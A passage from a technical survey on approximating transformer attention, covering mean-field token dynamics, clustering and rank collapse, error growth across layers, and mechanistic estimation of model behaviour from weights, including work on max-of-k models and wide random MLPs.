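| 16 | 0.99 | no guarantee | $32W$ |

An approximation is useful only if its error never exceeds a few times $W$, so only the first row helps with the covariance expansion. A wider range is acceptable for an average over a distribution, provided the text resembles that distribution. Normalised keys with 64 entries and gains of 1 correspond to the last row, where the cap does not guarantee any diffuseness at this length.

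A cap on the scores can't guarantee the gap that a sharp approximation needs, because equal scores satisfy any cap. It can only rule out the approximation, by forcing attention to spread when the text is long enough.

The measured range is often much narrower than the cap allows. With Gemma 2B's average range of 5.7, a row of 4,000 tokens has a participation number of at least 53.

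## Carrying an estimate through many layers

The approximations so far estimate a head's output from the token vectors it receives. In a deep model, those vectors already contain the errors of earlier approximations. These errors change both the values the next head averages and the scores that set its weights.

### From one layer's error to the next layer's scores

Suppose a query $q$ has an error $\delta q$, and the keys and values have errors $\delta k_j$ and $\delta v_j$. If the errors are small and $\beta = 1$, the head's output changes by about

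$$\delta o = \sum_j a_j\,\delta v_j + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-o)\,(q\cdot\delta k_j + k_j\cdot\delta q).$$

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, split the change in the same way. The first sum is an average of the value errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum comes from the changed weights and has no such limit, because long queries and keys magnify it.

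In a diffuse head, independent errors in the keys and values mostly cancel. With a participation number of 2,500, averaging makes independent value errors about 50 times smaller. An error in the query doesn't cancel this way, because it shifts all the scores in the row together. A bias that all the tokens share doesn't cancel either.

A sharp head copies the error in its top token's value at almost full strength, and errors in the scores may also make it copy the wrong token's value. Suppose the top two scores are 10 and 9.8, and errors of 0.15 change them to 9.85 and 9.95. Hard attention then switches from the first token's value to the second's. A softmax with $\beta = 50$ does nearly the same, since the first token's weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.007. At $\beta = 1$ the weight only falls from 0.550 to 0.475. The top token stays the same if the gap between the top two scores is more than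 twice the largest error in any score.

Small differences in an error's growth per layer compound over many layers. An error that grows by a factor of 1.02 per layer is 3.3 times as large after 60 layers, while one that grows by a factor of 1.2 is about 56,000 times as large. The larger factor is plausible. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a Lyapunov exponent (the average logarithm of the growth per step) of 0.196 for a language model that applies attention recurrently, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 per iteration.

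### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Theorists follow all the tokens through a deep model by treating them as particles that move from layer to layer. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet developed this approach from earlier work by Sander and colleagues. Rigollet reviews the results in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2026).

A layer adds the attention output to each token's vector, and normalisation then resets the vector's length to 1. If each layer changes the vectors only slightly, the layer number can serve as a continuous time $t$. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and token $i$ moves according to

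$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token turns without changing length. One unit of time corresponds to roughly one layer if the attention output is about as long as the token vector.

Each token attends most to the tokens most similar to it, and moves towards them. This increases the energy

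$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Z_i\left\|\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right\|^2 \ge 0,$$

where $Z_i$ is the softmax denominator for token $i$. The energy is highest when all tokens are at the same point. *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (2026) adds fixed token positions that also affect how strongly two tokens interact. In its version, which omits the softmax denominator, the energy still never decreases.

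With infinitely many tokens, a distribution $\mu_t$ replaces the list. The velocity $u(x)$ of a token at $x$ comes from the mean-field formula for a single diffuse head, and the distribution moves with the tokens:

$$\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\mu_t u) = 0, \qquad u(x) = P_x\left(\frac{\int e^{\beta x\cdot y}\,y\,d\mu_t(y)}{\int e^{\beta x\cdot y}\,d\mu_t(y)}\right).$$

The first equation is just the condition that tokens move without appearing or disappearing. With both equations, we can carry a diffuse approximation from layer to layer without tracking individual tokens.

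### Clusters and how long they last

In three or more dimensions, a finite set of tokens converges to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, at any temperature. All other stationary arrangements are unstable.

Tokens can need far more layers to merge into a single cluster than any real model has. In Rigollet's account, when tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts within a time of order $\beta$, and the groups then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. Two groups with cosine similarity $\rho$ approach each other on a timescale of about $e^{\beta(1-\rho)}$, so the closest pair merges first. For $\rho = 0.5$, this is about 55 units of time at $\beta = 8$ and about 500 million at $\beta = 40$. Normalised queries and keys with 64 entries and gains of 1 correspond to $\beta = 8$, so groups with $\rho = 0.5$ could last through most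 of a 60-layer model.

In the hard-maximum limit, the tokens don't move. All the vectors have length 1 and the matrices are the identity, so each token's highest score is with itself. Theorists studying this limit therefore don't let a token attend to itself, and each token then moves towards its nearest neighbour.

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, let $\beta$ grow slowly with the number of tokens and allow more general matrices. They find three phases:

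1. In a time of order 1, the tokens collapse onto a lower-dimensional subspace that depends on the query, key and value matrices.
2. In a time of order $\beta$, they gather into clusters or spread out within the subspace, again depending on the matrices.
3. If clusters formed, they merge in pairs over times that grow exponentially with $\beta$.

In the initial phase, attention is sharp but still has a simple form. A token at $x$ attends to tokens near the direction of $K^\top Qx$, so the head's output is close to $V$ times a unit vector in that direction. This estimate doesn't require listing the tokens or searching for the top score. But the proof assumes that the tokens cover the entire sphere, and no text is long enough for that in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

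### The equal-angle model and rank collapse

The equations become solvable when every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity $\rho$. By symmetry, the similarities then stay equal, and

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

Integrating this for 1,000 tokens that start at right angles gives the time until their similarity reaches 0.99.

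| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Time to reach a similarity of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 15 | about 6,100 |

The time rises steeply once $\beta$ exceeds $\log n$, which is 6.9 here. Above this critical value, tokens at right angles to each other attend mostly to themselves. It is reasonable to start the tokens at right angles because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Rigollet reports that simulations with 32 tokens closely match the model in 1,024 dimensions.

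Rank collapse occurs when token vectors come to point in nearly the same direction. The name comes from the fact that a matrix whose rows are all proportional has rank 1. Uniform attention with identity values shows how residual (skip) connections and normalisation slow the collapse. We can write each token's vector as a common part of length 1 plus a small difference.

- Without residual connections, every token becomes the average after one layer, and the differences vanish.
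- With residual connections and normalisation after each layer, the common part doubles before normalisation while the difference stays the same. The relative difference therefore halves in each layer, and after 60 layers it is about $10^{-18}$ of its original size.
- If the model instead normalises only the input to attention, each layer adds about 1 to the length of the common part. After 60 layers, the relative difference is still 1/61 of its original size.

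The equal-angle model gives the same contrast in continuous time. The quantity $1-\rho$, which is proportional to the square of the difference, shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ with normalisation after each layer and like $1/t^2$ with normalisation before each layer, as in most current language models.

Rank collapse makes a head's output easier to estimate, because an average of nearly equal values hardly depends on the attention weights. But the information that distinguishes the tokens is in their small differences. In the last case above, a difference that started as large as a token's full length has shrunk to less than 2% of that length, so an error of 1% of the length would be more than half as large as the remaining difference.

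### Fixed depth and unlimited depth

A text of $n$ tokens is only a sample from a distribution, so the tokens gradually move away from the paths that an infinite text would give them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps*, prove that for a fixed depth the error in a token's vector is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-p$, for any $p$ below ½. The weights may vary smoothly with depth, and the model may include feed-forward blocks. The original tokens must be independent, although attention makes them dependent after the first layer.

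The $1/\sqrt n$ rate relies on attention using the distribution only through averages. Without this property, the guaranteed rate would be $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$-dimensional tokens. With a million tokens and $d = 100$, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.87, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001.

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $n$ or $d$, but it can grow exponentially with depth. The proof uses Grönwall's inequality, by which an error that grows at a rate of at most $L$ is at most $e^{Lt}$ times its initial size after time $t$. At a fixed depth this factor is constant, but it can still be large. If it is 56,000, the bound for a million tokens is about 56, even though the vectors have length 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 300 billion tokens.

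*From Small to Large* (2025) gives a bound for a finite number of layers, with even worse constants. One condition for the bound includes a factor of 4 for every layer. For 12 layers and one-dimensional tokens, with all other constants equal to 1, it requires a text of about $7\times10^{26}$ tokens. Part of the difficulty is that every token in one layer supplies a key and a value to the next. Bohbot and colleagues point out that one badly estimated output can therefore dominate a later average, so the error has to be small for all queries at once.

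Clustering theorems cover unlimited depth but answer a different question.

| Result | Number of tokens | Depth | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token's error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ | $n$ compared with infinity | Fixed | Independent original tokens, bounded weights |
| All tokens reach one point | Finite | Unlimited | Identity matrices, any $\beta$ |
| The distribution shrinks exponentially fast to one point | Infinite | Unlimited | Small $\beta$, a smooth starting distribution with a nonzero mean |

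*Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the last result and also shows that it can't hold at every temperature. At $\beta = 100$, the paper constructs a distribution that has more than one cluster and never changes, whereas a finite set of tokens at the same $\beta$ would almost always end in one cluster. Taking the number of tokens to infinity before the depth can therefore give a different answer from taking the depth to infinity first.

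So one can't take a fixed-depth error bound and let the depth go to infinity. A theorem about the final state also doesn't determine where the tokens are at layer 60, which is what an estimate of a real model needs. Even if the true tokens all eventually clustered at one point and the estimated tokens did too, the two points could be different.

Treating layers as continuous time adds another error. For a model with random weights, *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) bounds the mean squared error by

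$$c\left(\frac1L+\frac{1}{m^{1/4}}\right)e^{cT},$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers, $m$ the width of the feed-forward blocks, $T$ the total time and $c$ a constant. With 48 layers and a width of 6,400, the bracket is 0.13, so even before the exponential factor the bound is too loose for precise estimates.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of the theory uses the same simple weights in every layer, leaves out feed-forward blocks, and lets tokens attend to later tokens. Several extensions each relax one or two of these assumptions.

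With a causal mask, the system as a whole no longer increases an energy. But Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, still prove that the tokens converge to one point when the value matrix is the identity, whatever the query and key matrices are. The first token attends only to itself, so it never moves, and all the others eventually join it. This can again take a very long time. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle at $\beta = 64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved before time 500.

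The value matrix also affects where tokens end up. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) studies separate layers instead of continuous time. If the value matrix is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue is positive and unique, then in the main stable state all tokens point along the corresponding eigenvector. Tokens can also split between that direction and its opposite. With several heads, a combination of their value and output matrices replaces the single value matrix. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, tokens can repel one another. Karagodin and colleagues found heads like this in ALBERT, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer.

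Tokens can still cluster when a transformer includes feed-forward blocks. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) adds the same block to every layer, with restrictions on its weights. For typical weights, the stationary distributions consist of separate points even when attention makes tokens repel one another. If tokens repel on a circle and $\beta$ is large, no tight cluster in a stable arrangement can contain more than about 57% of them. When tokens attract one another, the energy is still highest with all of them at one point, and the feed-forward block determines where that point is.

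Tests with trained weights support parts of this picture. When Altafini removed ALBERT's feed-forward blocks and simplified its normalisation, the tokens converged along the predicted direction. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025), Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues derived conditions under which tokens without normalisation shrink to zero or grow without limit. A 24-layer model trained to satisfy these conditions behaved as predicted once they removed its normalisation and feed-forward blocks. These experiments mainly check the mathematics, because they remove the components that the theory leaves out. More usefully, Pham and colleagues found groups of tokens moving in similar directions in the later layers of the complete model.

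Other complete models show signs of clustering. Rigollet reproduces measurements of ALBERT in which the cosine similarities between tokens become more concentrated near 1 in later layers. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a group of tokens with similarities of 1 in GPT-2 Medium, but not all tokens belonged to it.

The evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. *ShiftRAG* (2026) measured four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The covariance between different tokens' vectors generally increased with depth, while their effective rank, an estimate of how many directions they occupy, fell or stayed low. But covariance can increase just because vectors get longer, and one sink token with massive activations can lower the effective rank by itself. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that tokens in several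 Llama models became more similar to the sink with depth, but not consistently more similar to an ordinary token at position 50. This suggests that anyone building an approximation should separate the sink before testing whether the other tokens have collapsed.

### Error growth in trained models

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measured error growth by adding random noise to every weight matrix in a model's blocks and to every matrix's input. Some of these inputs are the outputs of attention heads, so the test is relevant to approximating heads. If $\eta$ is the size of the noise relative to the numbers it disturbs, the amplification is

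$$G = \frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}}{\eta},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and disturbed predictions.

| Model | Layers | Width | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 29.7 |
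| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 7.5 |

Noise of 1% changes GPT-2 Small's predictions by 0.0026 nats and GPT-2 XL's by only 0.0006. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Tarawneh's image transformers all have the same width, so comparing them does isolate it. As depth increased from 2 to 32 layers, amplification fell by about 15% with normalisation before each block and rose by about 12% with normalisation after it.

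Residual connections help explain why errors do not grow exponentially. If a model normalises before each block, the token vector's length grows roughly like the square root of the layer number. An error of fixed size in layer $l$ then contributes about $1/l$ to the total squared error, provided later layers neither enlarge nor shrink it. Over 60 layers, these contributions add up to 4.7, so the total error is 2.2 times the error from one layer. If the vector's length stayed the same, independent errors would add up to 7.7 times the error from one layer.

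These results are encouraging for approximations, but random noise is an easier case than the errors of a real approximation, because replacing every diffuse head with the same kind of average can produce biases that add up instead of cancelling. The errors may also be too large for a linear estimate. Next-token accuracy fell by half with 15% noise in GPT-2 Small and with 30% noise in GPT-2 XL. In Pythia-160M, the amplification with 0.2% noise was 1.56 times that with 1% noise, so even small errors didn't have proportional effects.

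Jaca and colleagues changed the starting vector of one token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the original change. In every layer, attention alone could enlarge some disturbances, so multiplying the layers' worst cases would have given a misleading prediction. A different model gave qualitatively the same results.

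Other measurements differ on where errors grow. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early layers damp disturbances and later ones amplify them. It introduces disturbances at intermediate layers and measures changes relative to the size of the activations, so the two patterns aren't directly comparable. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds very large amplification in later layers for disturbances of $10^{-10}$. Rounding can produce apparent amplification this large without growth. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding a value near 1 can introduce an error of about 0.0005, which is five million times as large as the disturbance.

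A safer test is to apply the actual approximation in one layer, run the rest of the model exactly and measure how much its predictions change. Repeating this with half the error shows whether the change is proportional to the error, and approximating several layers at once shows whether their errors cancel or add up.

Even a small error in the predictions can have large effects when a model generates text. In the experiments by Jaca and colleagues, the original and disturbed runs usually produced the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal vectors sometimes shrank. Eventually they produced different tokens, and from then on each run had different text as its input.

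## Estimating a model's average behaviour from its weights

Every approximation so far starts from the token vectors of a particular text. Mechanistic estimation instead uses the model's weights and a description of its possible inputs to estimate an average over all those inputs, such as how often the model answers correctly.

The usual way to estimate a model's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs. This works badly for rare behaviour, because 10,000 samples will probably contain no instance of something that happens once in a million inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a failure that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the failure requires all three can multiply their probabilities to get $10^{-18}$, but sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find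 one failure.

The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs out of $2^n$, and the only known argument about its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while the mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$ until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s.

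An attention head's average output over inputs is harder to estimate than its output for one row, where the scores and values are fixed. Across inputs, the scores, the top token and its value vary together, because a token's vector supplies both its key and its value. Suppose a token has weight 0.9 and value 1 on half of all inputs, and weight 0.1 and value 0 on the rest. It contributes 0.45 on average, but multiplying the average weight by the average value gives 0.25.

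Nobody can track every such relation in a large model, so researchers rely on the presumption of independence, as in the earlier estimate of twin primes. They revise an estimate when an argument links two of its parts. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and working out all twenty digits gives the true sum, 78.

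The presumption of independence can also fail badly. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the rules for the 27 rows, columns and boxes as independent, and gets 0.00003. Counting only grids whose boxes are already valid and treating the other 18 rules as independent raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about $7\times10^{21}$.

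### The largest of ten numbers

Wu (2024) had already applied the presumption to a complete attention model in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. The model is a small transformer trained to output the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. It has one attention head, vectors with 32 entries and no feed-forward blocks. Its answer comes from the last token, so only that token's attention row matters. Wu estimated the model's soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the right answer, over about $5.5\times10^{17}$ possible inputs.

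Wu represents each uncertain quantity by ten numbers, splitting its distribution into ten equally likely bins and storing the mean of each. To combine two quantities, Wu calculates the result for all 100 pairs of bin means, sorts the results and regroups them into ten bins. Using every pair equally amounts to treating the two quantities as independent. The estimate proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the largest number, $v$, and repeat the calculation for every possible $v$.
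2. Fix the last number too, because it supplies the query. The score of any number in any position then comes directly from the model's matrices. Find the distribution of the top number's score and that of a typical other token.
3. Combine the exponentials of these scores to get the distributions of the attention weights, then average over the last number.
4. Multiply weights by values and add the last token's direct contribution through the residual connection. This gives a distribution for each of the 64 logits, which are the model's scores for the possible answers.
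5. Apply the final softmax to get the average probability of $v$, and average over $v$ according to how often each number is the largest.

The number $v$ determines the right answer, the value the head should copy and usually the top score, so fixing it removes the most important dependence, though several others remain.

| Wu treats as independent | Why they are related |
|---|---|
| The exponentials in the softmax denominator | The ten numbers differ from one another and occupy different positions |
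| Another token's weight and its value | Both depend on that token's number |
| The weight on the largest number and the weights on the others | They sum to 1 |
| The head's output and the last token's direct contribution | The last number also supplies the query |
| The logits in the final softmax | They come from the same numbers and attention weights |

The calculation can therefore combine a high weight on the largest number with high weights on the others, so that the total exceeds 1.

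For the trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because a guess of 1 would also have been within 0.0001. Wu also made 100 copies of the model and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter. Wu then measured each copy's soft accuracy on 10,000 random inputs. The estimates for the copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The measurements have a standard error of at most half a point, so the estimator was less accurate than the sampling Wu used to check it.

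Using more bins consistently lowered the estimates. A bin's mean leaves out the spread within the bin, and when a probability is close to 1, spread in the logits lowers the average probability. Coarse bins therefore probably explain part of the overestimate, and the presumption of independence may explain the rest.

### How much sharp attention helps

Wu didn't report the model's attention weights, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from 151 models of the same design trained on a similar task, finding the largest of four numbers. A token's attention score rose by 1.236 on average for each step up in its number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the one just below it.

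If the scores in Wu's model rise by the same amount from each number to the next, its attention is sharp on most inputs but not all. In half of all inputs, the largest number is at least 5 above the next largest and gets at least 99.7% of the attention weight. In 16% of inputs, the two largest numbers differ by 1, and the largest gets only 71% to 78%. On average, about 5% of the weight goes to numbers other than the largest.

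Sharpness limits the error from treating an attention weight and a value as independent. The error in their average product is their covariance, whose magnitude is at most the product of their standard deviations. If the attention weight always lies between $1-\delta$ and 1, where $\delta$ is the small parameter for sharp heads, its standard deviation is at most $\delta/2$, so the error is at most $\delta/2$ times the standard deviation of the value.

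The trained model also has a large margin for error. In the models Gross and colleagues studied, attending fully to a number raises its logit about 22 above the others on average. Even if the head gives 71% of its attention to the largest number and 21% to the next, the right answer's logit leads by about 11, ignoring smaller contributions from the rest of the model. The right answer then has a probability of about 0.99998. A poor estimate of the attention weights would hardly change this probability, so the close match for the trained model is weak evidence that Wu's method estimates attention well. A better test would be to shrink all the attention scores, making attention more diffuse, and see how the estimator's error changes.

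There is reason to expect larger errors in a diffuse head. If weights and values are independent across the tokens of a row, the output is the plain average of the values. The true output can differ from that average by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{P}-1}$$

standard deviations of the values, where $P$ is the participation number. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, $P$ is about $0.37n$, and the limit is 1.3 standard deviations however long the text is. A large participation number makes an average stable, but it doesn't make the weights independent of the values.

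### Proofs instead of estimates

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on their models' accuracy, the share of inputs for which the right answer has the highest logit. The numbers in each input run from 0 to 63 and may repeat, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. A shorter proof has to replace some of this computation with knowledge of how the model works.

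The "cubic" proof needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because the head takes a weighted average, a model that is right with each of the other numbers separately is also right when they appear together. The proof assumes the least favourable order of the tokens.

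The "sub-cubic" proofs use the fact that attention grows with the size of a number. Attention scores barely depend on the query, and a number far below the largest gets little weight. Gross and colleagues therefore assume that all such numbers affect the output as badly as the worst of them would, instead of checking each one. In some of these proofs, they also replace the matrix of scores with its strongest pattern, "attend to larger numbers", which is around 620 times as strong as the next.

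The table gives average bounds over the models, and the approximate number of arithmetic operations in each proof.

| Proof | Bound, four numbers | Operations | Bound, ten numbers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | 99.88% (estimated) | $2^{86}$ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ | 91.4% | $2^{28}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | 67.4% | $2^{23}$ |

For models that find the largest of four numbers, the cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16, and its guaranteed accuracy is a further 25 points lower. With 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

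The bounds loosen because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of the errors it leaves unexplained. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound on accuracy became useless. In an example from Topos Institute slides on this work (2024), an exact error of about 1.8 grows to about 97 when bounded recursively. The bounds were better in models where the strongest pattern dominated the scores more, so a more accurate account of the attention leads to a tighter proof.

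According to the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Wu's estimator roughly mirrors the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. For ten numbers, the cubic bound is more than 8 points below the models' average accuracy, while Wu's estimate for the trained model was off by 0.002 points. However, the estimate comes with no guarantee, and it was much less accurate on the noisy copies.

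The Center considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, and later results haven't solved this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which represents the activations of several layers using one shared set of features. In these proofs, each layer can multiply the previous layer's error, as in the worst-case bounds for deep mean-field models. The method gives useful bounds within a single feed-forward layer but not for a whole model.

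### When width is the small parameter

Mechanistic estimation has a much stronger result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of feed-forward layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes a particular network with random weights and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs.

Cumulant propagation describes the activations in each layer by their means, covariances and higher cumulants, which measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. It computes the effect of a weight matrix on these cumulants exactly, but approximates the effect of the nonlinear function between layers, discarding cumulants above some order $K$.

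Width makes it safe to discard them. Each neuron receives a randomly weighted sum of $n$ others, where $n$ is the width, and the covariance between two different neurons is typically only of order $1/\sqrt n$. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink in this way, so Wilson Wu and colleagues separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When they left out this correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. With the correction, the mean squared error is of order $1/n^K$.

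For networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions, estimating the average from the weights with a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ provably takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times as long.

The advantage also appears at realistic widths. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power $K$. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around 1 in 570,000, with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

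The theorem bounds the error averaged over random networks, so it gives no guarantee for trained ones. Training can produce weights for which the high-order cumulants are the largest, and discarding them would then be a mistake. The Center therefore doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes mechanistic methods the Center has found for other random problems, including the permanents of random matrices.

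### What a theorem for attention would need

No comparable theorem for transformers seems to exist. The Center named random transformers as a possible project in 2025, and in 2026 it still described extending the MLP work to transformers as a task it could give to an outside academic.

For a single head with a fixed query and independent tokens, a standard expansion of the average of a ratio shows what such a theorem could look like. Let $w = e^{s}$ be a token's exponentiated score and $\mu = \mathbb{E}[wv]/\mathbb{E}[w]$ the mean-field output. The head's average output over texts of $n$ tokens is then

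$$\mathbb{E}[o] = \mu - \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2(v-\mu)]}{\mathbb{E}[w]^2} + \dots$$

Suppose the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each token's value equals its score. Then $\mu = \sigma^2$ and the correction is $-\sigma^2e^{\sigma^2}/n$. With 10,000 tokens and $\sigma = 1$, the estimate is 1 and the correction is −0.0003. With $\sigma = 3$, the estimate is 9 and the correction is −7.3, so the expansion is useless. The small parameter is $e^{\sigma^2}/n$, which is about one over the participation number and corresponds to $1/n$ for wide MLPs.

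For a sharp head, the average output is within $2V\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ of the average value of the top token, where $V$ is the length of the largest value vector and $\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ is the average weight outside the top token. This bound doesn't assume independence. But computing the average value of the top token still requires finding which token has the top score on each input and what its value is, as Wu did by going through all 64 possible maximums. Listing the cases for ordinary text would be far harder.

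Letting the query vary makes the problem harder in both limits. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the usual rules for passing means and variances through a linear layer don't apply to attention scores, because both the query and the key depend on the input. If the 64 entries of a query and a key are all independent standard normal variables, the average of $e^{\beta s}$ is infinite once $\beta$ reaches 8, because rare, very long queries dominate it. Yet the head's output can never be longer than its longest value vector. An estimator therefore has to take the ratio for each query before averaging over queries.

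Existing methods for tracking uncertainty through a network avoid this difficulty by simplifying attention. One passes only the means through the queries and keys. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) describes another, which treats the attention weights as fixed and passes on only the variance of the values. According to the paper, errors compound across layers when a method tracks each entry's variance but ignores covariances, and tracking all the covariances takes too much computation in a large language model.

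The theorem would also need a suitable description of the tokens. Gaussian tokens give the simple linear formula described earlier. However, *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) notes that this linearity prevents the head from selecting different tokens for different queries, and that a mixture of several Gaussians restores this ability. But a mixture has more parameters to track, and attention in one layer may turn it into a more complicated distribution in the next.

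Making the model wider isn't enough to make attention outputs Gaussian. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) explains that they become Gaussian if the number of heads also grows without limit, but are often non-Gaussian in real transformers, which have finitely many heads and the usual scaling of scores. All the entries of a head's output share the same attention weights, so random variation in those weights doesn't average out across the entries. The small parameter therefore has to come from the attention rows or the number of heads.

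A theorem for several layers must also limit how errors accumulate. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) proves that in infinitely wide transformers, certain sampling errors don't grow with the length of the text as they pass from block to block. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) tracks covariances from layer to layer by assuming uniform attention. Both average over random weights, so they describe a typical network and can't give a separate estimate for each network. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, because it bounds how far a head's weighted mean and covariance over a sample of Gaussian tokens can be from their expected values, and carries these bounds through several layers.

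Trained weights remain the largest obstacle. Gabriel Wu's thesis tested simplified mechanistic methods for estimating the probability that small language models produce rare outputs. The models had one to four layers, according to a talk summary, *Low probability estimation*. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still.

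In the model that finds the largest number, the attention pattern is simple enough for a person to find and build into the estimate. The Center hopes to do this automatically in larger models by recording structure as training creates it. In 2026, it wrote that it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.
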